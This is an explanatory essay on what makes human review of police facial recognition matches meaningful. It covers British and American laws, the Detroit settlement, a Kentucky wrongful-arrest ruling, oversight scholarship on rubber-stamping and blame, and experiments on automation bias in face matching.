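William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, replied on 17 November. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans but said they lacked detail in several areas. He asked which safeguards would be in the legislation and which in the code, how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. He also asked what "meaningful oversight" would look like in practice. Webster was mainly concerned with how an outside body would supervise the police, but his question applies equally to the officer who reviews an alert.

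Webster saw differences in practice between forces at recent live deployments. This is a good argument for a national code, because a passer-by's protection against a false alert should not depend on which force runs the deployment. The division of rules between the Act and the code also matters, because ministers can usually revise a code more easily than a statute.

The government plans to legislate through the Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet put before Parliament when Webster replied. The announcement gives no start date for the watchdog or the code. Until they exist, British reviewers will continue to work under the current patchwork of rules.

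### American laws that require human review

American rules on face matches take three approaches. Some require a trained person to review the decision, some forbid police from relying on the match alone, and some require independent evidence. A state can combine these approaches.

Washington passed the first detailed state law of this kind in 2020, and Colorado adopted a similar one in 2022. Both require "meaningful human review" when a public agency uses facial recognition to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The review must come from one or more people who have authority to change the decision and have been trained in the system's capabilities and limits and in how to interpret its output.

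These definitions specify who the reviewer is and what power they have but, like the AI Act's list of abilities, not what the reviewer must do. Someone who approved every match without comparing the faces could therefore still qualify. The word "meaningful" might give a court grounds to object, but the statutory definition of the phrase would weaken that argument.

Both states also require agencies to keep records sufficient for public reporting and for auditing compliance with the agencies' own policies. An auditor can use these records to confirm that a trained person reviewed each decision, but can determine whether the reviewer caught errors only if the records also show which matches proved false.

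### Laws against relying on the match alone

Maryland's 2024 law bars police from using a face match as the sole basis for probable cause or a positive identification. Probable cause is the level of justification the US Constitution requires for an arrest or a search warrant. Washington, Colorado and Alabama also bar police from basing probable cause on a match alone.

Compliance with these laws depends on the evidence, not on the reviewer's state of mind. A detective who studies the two pictures for an hour and sincerely accepts the match has reviewed it meaningfully, but still has no other evidence.

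The protection offered by a ban on relying solely on a facial recognition match depends on what counts as other evidence. If the suspect is about the same height as the thief in a shop's video, the match is no longer the only evidence, even though thousands of other people are that height. To address this, Maryland combines the ban with a requirement that additional, independently obtained evidence support the match. A statute that forbids only "sole" reliance leaves more room for weak evidence such as height.

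A 2022 Virginia law goes further in one respect by barring police from using a match to help establish probable cause in a sworn application for an arrest or search warrant. A defendant can still use one as evidence of innocence. Detectives therefore need other evidence to get a warrant, but a magistrate who doesn't know about the facial recognition search may not realise that it led to that evidence.

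### Corroboration in Detroit

Detroit's rules deal with evidence that only appears independent. They come from the city's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested in 2020 after a false facial recognition match. The city paid him $300,000 (ReligiousLiberty.TV, 2026) and agreed to change how its police use the technology.

Detroit police may not arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. Before putting the person in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime.

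This restriction makes sense because a search selects candidates by their resemblance to the probe image. If the culprit is not in the database, the top candidate may be an innocent person who looks very much like him. A witness who remembers the culprit well could then choose that innocent person. The witness's choice would seem to confirm the match, but both identifications would result from the same resemblance.

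Evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face, such as stolen goods in his flat or proof that he was at work at the time, is much less likely to repeat a facial recognition error. Gathering it takes longer than comparing the photographs again, but it can expose a false match even when the two faces are almost impossible to tell apart.

The settlement also requires training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The agreement binds only Detroit, and a federal court can enforce it for four years.

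### Federal agencies and high-impact AI

Federal agencies have separate rules in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. AI is "high-impact" under the memorandum if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. A face match that leads directly to detention seems to qualify. An agency that treats matches only as leads could argue that later evidence was the principal basis.

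Agencies must test high-impact systems before deploying them, assess their likely effects and monitor the results. They must also train operators, provide suitable human oversight and accountability, and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices. They must stop using systems that do not comply, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

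The memorandum covers more stages of a system's life cycle than the state laws do, but it is less specific about the reviewer. It does not require two people, separate judgements or evidence independent of the match. It also does not apply to city and state police, who make most American arrests.

### The Kentucky ruling

In November 2026 a federal court in Kentucky considered whether a facial recognition match alone can justify an arrest under the Constitution. Alain Vizcay Osorio had sued Ryan Kilmer, a Florence police detective, after being arrested for check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges when Osorio showed he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

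Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", ID Tech reports. He also found that Kilmer did not, at this stage, have qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued for damages unless they violated clearly established rights. The court also rejected the idea that a detective can leave the judgement about probable cause to software, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison tools. A person must weigh the evidence, and the match must have some independent support.

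The facts alleged in the lawsuit make the ruling more relevant to human review. Kilmer ran the search himself on a still from the bank's security video. According to Uniting Now (2026), in *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN*, the software returned an old booking photo of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. Kilmer allegedly settled on Osorio without investigating further, although Osorio and the suspect had different haircuts, head shapes and facial features.

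If this account is accurate, there was a human in the loop, because Kilmer chose between two names. Having two names was a reason for doubt, since at most one could be right. His choice did not supply the missing corroboration, so the ruling supports a strict view of human review, under which an officer's agreement with the software is not enough for an arrest.

The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which meant assuming the alleged facts were true and deciding whether they would give the plaintiff a valid claim. Kilmer could still win after the evidence comes out. Other courts do not have to follow a district judge's ruling, and this one leaves open how much corroboration is enough.

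Police guidance in Kentucky already took the same position. A template policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) warns that facial recognition does not by itself establish probable cause, and Osorio's complaint alleges that Florence's own policy treated matches only as leads. The state's model policy, from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, requires agencies to keep and promptly update records of every facial recognition examination. It also calls for a minimum accuracy across demographic groups but leaves the percentage blank for each agency to fill in. A detective can still ignore a written rule, but the rule can help a plaintiff show that the detective should have known better.

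An Ohio judge had reached a similar conclusion about a search warrant in *State v. Tolbert*, a murder case. The defence compared the facial recognition match to an anonymous tip, which cannot establish probable cause on its own. The judge agreed and excluded the evidence from the search, and prosecutors appealed, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. The ACLU also accuses the detective of concealing the use of facial recognition. A judge considering a warrant can also review a match, but only if the police disclose it.

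In *The Face of Criminality*, Jones (2026) proposes regulating the technology with special warrants. If police needed a warrant before running a search, a judge could prevent unjustified searches. But the judge would rule before there was a match to assess, so police would still need to corroborate a match before making an arrest.

The table compares the main British and American rules by who does the review, when it happens, how independent it must be and what record it leaves.

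| Rule | Who reviews | When | Independence required | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police live policy | Trained engagement officer, with an operator's support | After an alert, before any approach | No separate second judgement | Video normally deleted within 31 days, watchlist within 24 hours |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Anyone whose involvement is "meaningful" | While taking the decision | Not defined | None specified in the test |
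| Washington and Colorado | Trained person with authority to alter the decision | When a decision has legal or similar effects | No second reviewer; match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause | Records sufficient for public reporting and audits |
| Maryland | Police, then a judge if they seek a warrant | Before police rely on the match for probable cause or identification | Additional, independently obtained evidence | Prosecutors disclose use of the technology to the defence |
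| Detroit settlement | Investigating officers | Before a line-up and before an arrest | Independent, reliable evidence linking the person to the crime | Audit of warrant cases since 2017 |
| Federal memorandum M-25-21 | Trained staff chosen by the agency | Before deployment and during use | "Suitable" oversight, with no second reviewer specified | Documented impact assessments and waivers |
| Kentucky ruling | Officer who decides on the arrest | Before the arrest | Corroboration of the match | None set by the ruling; the state's model policy requires records of every examination |

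## What makes review meaningful, and how approving everything can comply

European, British and American rules call for oversight that is "effective", "meaningful" or "suitable", but mostly don't specify what the reviewer has to do. Scholars in law, psychology and philosophy have tried to define what a real check requires, and some doubt that people can provide one.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

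In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An officer in a police identification unit could complete her training, sit at the screen all day and have written authority to reject any match, yet still lack any of the four.

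Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a decision that nobody acts on. The officer's authority would be a pseudo-option if her supervisor passed every match she rejected to her colleagues until one of them approved it.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. The officer may understand similarity scores well but have only a small, blurred face to look at and no date for the older photograph. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the AI Act mentions understanding a system's output but not its input, which in a face search is the probe image. The officer would need to know if a colleague had sharpened that image. People who see the system's answer first also tend to notice details that fit it, so she might notice that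 the hairlines are similar and miss that the ears are different.

Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through with it, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which could be so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Exhaustion can have the same effect. They count even a split-second reaction as self-controlled, as when a worker hits the stop button to save someone from a factory robot. So a two-second review of a face match doesn't necessarily show a lack of self-control, but it leaves little time to learn anything about the two faces.

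A reviewer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. An officer who reviews a match in a case she is also investigating may badly want it to be right. A duty to explain decisions may make reviewers more careful, but if they must file a report only when they override the system, they may approve matches to avoid justifying themselves. The Metropolitan Police's policy on retrospective searches partly avoids this problem because users write a report for each match they accept.

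On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An effective overseer is such a person who also has fitting intentions. The AI Act covers the first three conditions reasonably well, but Sterz and colleagues find little in it about intentions. Employers may have more influence over intentions than lawmakers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to job design and suggests that motivating, satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely.

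The conditions help show why a check failed, but they don't set a minimum standard. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, because the answer depends on the setting. The conditions would be little help to a court deciding whether ten seconds was long enough to compare two faces.

### Approval as a gate, correction as a switch

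Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, try to clear up the confusion over humans "in" and "on" the loop by looking at what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux call the person a "gate", or a human in the loop, if the decision cannot take effect without them, and a "switch", or a human on the loop, if the process continues unless they intervene. A well-known scale of automation places these arrangements next to each other. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes it in time. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between the two levels.

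Police can act on a live alert only if an officer approves it, whereas the deployment continues unless a commander suspends it. An inattentive commander therefore lets a faulty operation continue, while an inattentive officer should, in theory, bring it to a halt because alerts would go unapproved. But an officer with 40 matches waiting can approve them all with 40 clicks, so requiring approval guarantees that someone acts but not that they think about each match first.

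Baum and Laux therefore conclude that someone who must click "approve" for every decision, but does so without real judgement, is not an overseer. They assign oversight to the "switch", a person ready and able to monitor the process and intervene when necessary. One person can hold both roles, but she is then checking a process she also runs. Where this is unavoidable, they suggest having someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions, or having the system show operators when their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

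Baum and Laux's view that oversight is always corrective is hard to reconcile with Article 14(5) of the AI Act. The article is about oversight, but it sets up two gates by requiring two confirmations before anyone acts on an identification. They say they are not interpreting the Act's terms, and their distinction is useful even if oversight is not always corrective. A gate can protect people if the person in charge of it would reject a wrong match.

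Baum and Laux argue that a supervisor who watches closely and never intervenes still contributes something if a faulty output would have prompted her to act. The same is true of a reviewer who approves every output. At Oxford Circus, where the police recorded no false alerts, officers who accepted every alert may have done their job perfectly. Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without making a judgement that could have led to rejection, and a list of approvals cannot show whether the reviewer would have rejected a wrong match.

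### How approving everything can pass an inspection

Suppose an officer approves every match within two seconds. Her employer can still show her training certificate, a job description that gives her authority to reject matches, a working "reject" button and a complete log. An inspector who checks only that these exist might find nothing wrong.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes that assessors check whether an operator can take control at any time, whether operators are able to supervise the system and intervene, and whether the organisation has defined and documented its human oversight arrangements. The officer could pass all of these checks, because they concern what she is able to do and what her employer has written down.

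In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that checklists may establish compliance without effective oversight. Their example items include whether overseers know they tend to overtrust AI, whether they have had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. They also warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". An organisation could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible.

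The alternative is to test the reviewers. Staff would work with the system for a set period while researchers counted how many faulty outputs they noticed and correctly overrode. This would expose the two-second officer quickly, but it requires people who know how to run such studies, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear whether an organisation should repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two methods by testing reviewers when the checklist gives no clear answer.

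Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a system "quasi-automated" if people serve only as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automated process. His concern is that rules for fully automated decisions stop applying once a person is present, however little that person does. He proposes seven signs to look for:

- how much time the person has
- how well qualified they are for the task
- how much legal liability they bear if something goes wrong
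- how much support they receive
- whether they must adapt to the system or it serves them
- whether they have all the relevant information
- whether they have authority to change the decision and regularly do so

One of Wagner's examples is police searches of air passengers based on booking records and social media data. Officers can in theory ignore the software's suggestions, but Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that they do. Police also use the searches to test the software, so even a search that finds nothing is useful to them. Wagner also cites the EU's border agency, which says a border guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

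This evidence is fairly thin. The 12 seconds apply to travellers in general, not to those the software has flagged, and Wagner's view of how officers behave rests partly on conversations with people who know the field. In the Belgian passenger data case, reviewers rejected most of the software's hits. These reviewers worked at an earlier stage than the officers who search passengers, so a process may be quasi-automated at one stage and involve real judgement at another.

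### Why the override rate proves little

Wagner treats rare disagreement with the machine as a sign that the reviewer has too little agency. Some official data protection guidance similarly warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This makes the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, an attractive measure of oversight, and it is easy to calculate from a log.

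Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches, of which 50 are wrong. One reviewer rejects 50 matches at random, which is an override rate of 5%. Since 5% of all the matches are wrong, this reviewer catches 2.5 wrong matches on average. A second reviewer has the same override rate but compares the faces carefully, and rejects 40 wrong matches and 10 correct ones.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Wrong matches caught | Correct matches rejected | Wrong matches approved | Wrong share of approvals |
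|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5% |
| Rejects 50 at random | 5% | 2.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 5% |
| Compares carefully | 5% | 40 | 10 | 10 | About 1% |

The random reviewer is no better than a rubber stamp at separating wrong matches from correct ones. An approved match is just as likely to be wrong as an unreviewed one, and the police have lost 47.5 good leads because the reviewer rejected them.

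A low override rate does not prove that a reviewer is careless. If only one match in 1,000 were wrong, a perfect reviewer would override 0.1% of matches. A police force that set a 5% override target would then push its staff to reject correct matches.

A reviewer's rejection rates for wrong matches and for correct ones are more informative than the override rate. The careful reviewer rejects 80% of the wrong matches and about 1% of the correct ones, while the random reviewer rejects 5% of each. To calculate these rates, a police force has to know which matches were wrong, including those the reviewer approved. Those errors can be hard to find, because a wrong match that was approved may look like an ordinary dead end in an investigation. Once someone has independently established the number of errors, the override rate becomes useful too. If 50 of the 1,000 matches were wrong and the override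 rate was zero, the reviewer approved all 50.

### What a second reviewer adds

Requiring two people to approve a match can catch more errors, but the benefit depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

Suppose each reviewer misses a wrong match with probability *p*, and the match goes ahead only if both approve it. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that both miss it is *p*². If their mistakes have a correlation of *r*, the probability becomes

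*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term comes from the definition of correlation. The covariance of the two reviewers' misses is the probability that both miss the match, minus *p*². Dividing the covariance by the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), gives *r*, and rearranging gives the formula. The table uses *p* = 0.3 and the same 50 wrong matches.

| Correlation between their mistakes | Probability that both miss a wrong match | Wrong matches approved, out of 50 |
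|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0 | 9% | 4.5 |
| *r* = 0.6 | 21.6% | 10.8 |
| *r* = 1 | 30% | 15 |

A single reviewer would approve 15 wrong matches. Adding an independent second reviewer would cut this to 4.5, but adding one who always makes the same mistakes as the first would not reduce it. In either case, the log would show two approvals for each accepted match.

Two reviewers may make the same mistake because the second knows what the first decided, and a police force can prevent that by hiding the first decision. But the mistake may also come from comparing the same blurred pictures of two people who look alike, and hiding the decision won't fix that. Evidence independent of the pictures, which Detroit police need before a line-up, would help more.

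If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of correct matches, adding a second reviewer also raises the share of good leads that police lose from 5% to almost 10%. The formula assumes that *p* stays the same, but reviewers may look less carefully when they know a colleague will check the same match.

### The difficulty of monitoring a machine

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem of supervising automated systems decades before police used facial recognition. It dealt mainly with industrial plants, where engineers had automated the controls and left an operator to watch for faults. Engineers install such a system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working well.

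Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Keeping a log does not solve the problem, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Operators also lose skills they no longer use. The most reliable systems may therefore require the most operator training, because operators get the least practice with them.

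The half-hour limit applies more to an operator who watches live video than to an officer who responds to alerts, because an alert acts as an alarm that draws attention to a particular face. Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events, but asked who would notice if the alarm system failed. In London, the operator could not notice such a failure because of the blurring in the live video.

Bainbridge's deeper objection is that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the person who monitors it has no sound basis for deciding which ones to accept. She called this "an impossible task". In a search of millions of police records, nobody can check whether the software found the most similar faces, so the reviewer can only decide whether the results look acceptable.

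This objection is weaker when the reviewer has information the software lacks, as an officer does when face to face with a passer-by. Software may be far better at searching millions of photographs, but it is not necessarily better at deciding whether the passer-by is the person on the watchlist. A reviewer who sees only the two pictures the software compared is closer to Bainbridge's operator.

### Who takes the blame

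A reviewer with little control over a system may still get the blame when it fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology at the operator's expense.

Elish's main examples are a plane crash and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. At the plant, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which was full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Many newspapers blamed human error.

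The operators did make the accident worse, which Elish does not deny, but they had acted on misleading information from a badly designed control room, and managers had ignored repeated problems with the plant's filters. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operators had causal power without epistemic access. The plant also had at least two of every safety system, yet several failed together, just as two reviewers can make the same mistake.

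After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020, the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the people who used it. The police chief later blamed the investigation, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but considers the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to introduce the system.

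People who work with a faulty machine do not always become crumple zones. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the software rather than the technicians. Elish notes that investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about the accidents, and that the technicians could not have known the machine was malfunctioning.

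Blaming the reviewer is sometimes fair. Nothing suggests that the Kentucky detective Ryan Kilmer had only seconds to decide, so if the allegations against him are true, he could have investigated further. Elish's description better fits a constable who must act on an alert before a passer-by disappears into a station, and who doesn't know how poor the watchlist photograph is.

A purely formal role could weaken reviewers' sense of responsibility without protecting them from blame. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than people who had such a choice.

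### Green's case against oversight policies

Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches depend on people overseeing algorithms effectively, which they mostly cannot do.

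Green shares Wagner's worry that a nominal reviewer is enough to avoid a ban on solely automated decisions. Discretion to overrule an algorithm helps only if people know when to use it, and he cites studies in which they followed bad advice and rejected good advice. He also doubts the usual ways of making review meaningful, because training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust the output more, even when it is wrong.

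Green then argues that ineffective oversight itself does harm, because a human check sounds reassuring and so lets governments adopt tools they would otherwise have to improve or abandon. His example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a software score of a defendant's risk of reoffending as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this circular, because a score has no purpose unless it can change decisions, and if it does change them, it has to be good enough to do so.

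By the same reasoning, Green would want a police force to fix or stop using a face search that it would not trust without frequent human corrections. He wants agencies to prove that oversight works before they rely on it.

However, Green's evidence about human ability comes largely from risk scores and other predictions. Face matches differ because a reviewer can compare the two faces and often make further enquiries, while nobody can see from looking at a defendant whether he will reoffend.

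Green also objects to some tools no matter how well people check them. Even if a reviewer prevented every stop based on a false match, the cameras would still scan everyone who walked past. Green fears that better review would make it harder to object to the surveillance itself.

### Whether a weak check is better than none

Sterz and colleagues reply that critics should not dismiss human oversight before establishing what makes it effective. The research they review is mixed, and in some studies people did find a system's errors. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. He also accepts that better design could improve oversight, but doubts it could solve the problem completely.

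Adding a reviewer to a very accurate system could make its results worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than 100 studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people, and improved it where the AI was not. This evidence seems to count against a more modest defence of review, that a reviewer who catches only some errors still prevents some harm.

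But overall performance may be the wrong measure for a safeguard. Suppose a weak reviewer sees the same 1,000 matches, of which 50 are wrong, and rejects 20 wrong ones and 40 correct ones. Total errors rise from 50 to 70 (30 wrong matches accepted plus 40 correct ones rejected), but the number of people at risk from a wrong match falls from 50 to 30. If arresting an innocent person is much worse than losing a lead, this reviewer does more good than harm.

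That defence assumes that police would use the system even without a reviewer. If lawmakers would otherwise have banned it, the 20 people whom the weak reviewer protected would not have been falsely matched in the first place, and the other 30 were exposed because lawmakers allowed the system on the promise of review. Police without the technology would still make mistakes, for instance by relying on a witness with a poor memory, so the fair comparison is between the system and the methods they would use instead.

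A weak check can also do harm if it makes others less careful. Suppose that without a reviewer, investigators would suspect every match, and their enquiries would expose 25 of the 50 wrong ones. If they skip those enquiries because a colleague has already approved the match, 30 wrong matches go undetected instead of 25. The Metropolitan Police's warning that a search report is not an expert comparison could prevent this if investigators still make their own enquiries.

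## Experiments on people checking face matches

In a laboratory, psychologists know which photographs show the same person, so they can count the wrong matches that people approve, which police can seldom do for their own reviewers.

### Choosing from a candidate list

Australian passport staff use face recognition software to look for people who apply for a second passport under another name. The software searches the passport database for faces like the applicant's and returns a candidate list, and a staff member decides whether the applicant is on it. White, Dunn and colleagues recreated this task with real passport photographs in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). Each list showed eight faces the software had picked from more than a million. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants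 had to pick out the applicant or answer that the applicant was not there.

In the first experiment, 36 students judged 300 lists each. They answered correctly for 45% of adult applicants, 41% of adolescents and 39% of children. The adults' photographs were almost ten years apart on average and the children's only about six, but children's faces change faster.

The second experiment compared 48 untrained people with 24 passport staff who used the software in their daily work and 7 specialist examiners who investigated suspected fraud. Each participant had up to 18 seconds for each of 180 lists. The untrained people were right 47.6% of the time, the passport staff 48.1% and the examiners 69.1%. The passport staff averaged eight years in the job, but those with longer service did no better. Individual scores among the staff and examiners ranged from 20% to 85%.

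Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly better than the passport staff, without finding any duplicates. The examiners did better because they picked the wrong face less often, but they were as likely as everyone else to overlook an applicant who was on the list. Their skill is useful in a police search, where picking the wrong face can lead to an innocent person's arrest.

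Facial recognition software makes the reviewer's task difficult because it picks out faces that look alike. In older experiments with ten-face line-ups that people had put together, participants made errors about 30% of the time. A search of a million photographs finds much closer lookalikes, so a larger database can make the reviewer's job harder, although it is also more likely to include the right person.

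These results provide little evidence about automation bias, because the participants saw the eight faces in random order, without ranks or scores. The lists also included the applicant unrealistically often. By one estimate, 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent, so staff almost never see a list with the applicant on it. Seven examiners are too few to show how good examiners are in general.

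Other research supports the finding about experience. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs, and in a separate test they did no better than students. Natural ability seems to matter more. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional skill at recognising faces, scored 76% on the candidate list test, compared with 69% for examiners and 46% for students. The difference between super-recognisers and examiners was not statistically significant.

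### Telling faces apart and saying "same"

A reviewer might approve a wrong match because she can't tell the two faces apart, or because she notices a difference but is inclined to answer "same" anyway. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in research on perception, separates these explanations. It assumes that each pair of faces gives the reviewer some impression of likeness, and that she answers "same" if the impression is stronger than a personal cutoff. If she lowers her cutoff, she accepts more correct matches and more wrong ones, just as face recognition software does when its threshold is lowered.

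Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs that she calls "same", and *F* the share of different-person pairs that she calls "same". The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Her sensitivity, or ability to tell the pairs apart, is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

and her criterion, the position of her cutoff, is

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A *d′* of zero means she is guessing. A positive *c* means she is reluctant to say "same", and a negative *c* means she leans towards saying it. If *H* is 70% and *F* is 19%, the two *z* values are 0.52 and −0.88, so *d′* is 1.40 and *c* is 0.18.

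White and colleagues found no significant difference between their three groups in criterion, the tendency to favor answering "match" or "non-match". The examiners therefore seem to have been better at telling faces apart, rather than simply more cautious.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, used this theory to study how seeing a decision first affects people's own decisions. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces, and excluded 33 people who had misjudged easy pairs of celebrities. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to either a computer or another human. Each pair had one label in half of the booklets and the opposite label in the other half, so the labels contained no useful information.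 Volunteers rated their certainty on a seven-point scale.

| Label | Same-person pairs called "same" | Different-person pairs called "same" | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels had no clear effect on how well volunteers could tell the faces apart (sensitivity), but a "same person" label made them more willing to answer "same" (a change in criterion). Near the middle of the scale, the shift was large enough to turn "I am not sure" into "I am somewhat certain this is the same person". If these rates applied to 50 wrong matches, reviewers would approve between 12 and 13 of them if they were labeled "same person", and between 8 and 9 if they were labeled "different people".

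This is a particular problem for police because every live alert in effect carries a "same person" label, so any bias towards the label makes officers more likely to approve the match.

The labels influenced volunteers equally whether they came from a computer or from other people, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%). This suggests that the effect is not specific to machines. A second officer who knows that a colleague has accepted a match may be more inclined to accept it too.

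Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, had already found that wrong labels made people less accurate, and suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues dispute this explanation because distraction should have made people worse at telling the faces apart. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small loss of this ability (sensitivity), but there is much clearer evidence of a shift in criterion, which is how readily people judge that two faces match.

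A label may also influence people more when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people moved further towards the algorithm's answer when the faces were masked. Police often have to work with partly covered or blurred faces, and those are the cases where they most need an independent judgement.

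### People with help from an accurate algorithm

Real systems are usually right, and labels that are right only half the time help no one. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, therefore ran five online experiments with more realistic algorithms. Participants first judged 84 pairs of faces alone. For another 84 pairs, most participants saw an algorithm's answer before judging. A control group had no help in either half and did not improve.

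The real algorithm used in the experiments got every pair right, so Carragher and Hancock had to add mistakes. In the first four experiments, they reversed its answer on the pairs closest to its threshold, where it came nearest to being wrong. In the fifth, they chose pairs that people had found especially easy or hard.

| Accuracy of the algorithm | What varied | People alone | People with its answers |
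|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Answer only | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Answer and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | Participants knew its accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Participants did not know its accuracy | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | Participants knew its accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | Participants did not know its accuracy | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| 90.5% | Mistakes on easy pairs | 75.3% | 82.9% |
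| 90.5% | Mistakes on hard pairs | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Every accurate algorithm helped people, but the average participant with its help still did worse than the algorithm alone. Only the participants with the 54.8% algorithm did better than their algorithm, and they had already done so without its help. In the first experiment, the algorithm's help reduced the average participant's mistakes from about 21 in 84 pairs to about 14, while the algorithm alone made 2. Participants knew how accurate it was and could have matched its score by copying every answer, so they must have overruled it many times when it was right.

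People also missed many of the algorithm's mistakes. When the algorithm gave the wrong answer in the first experiment, accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on same-person pairs and 15 points on different-person pairs, although these figures come from only four pairs. A wrong answer lowered accuracy even on easy pairs that at least 89% of people had got right alone. This counts against the common assumption that a person will at least catch obvious errors.

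The poor algorithm did little harm to participants' performance, even when they did not know how poor it was, so they evidently didn't accept its answers without question. Reviewers may therefore be able to recognise a system that is wrong nearly half the time, but it is much harder to spot the occasional wrong answer from a system that is nearly always right.

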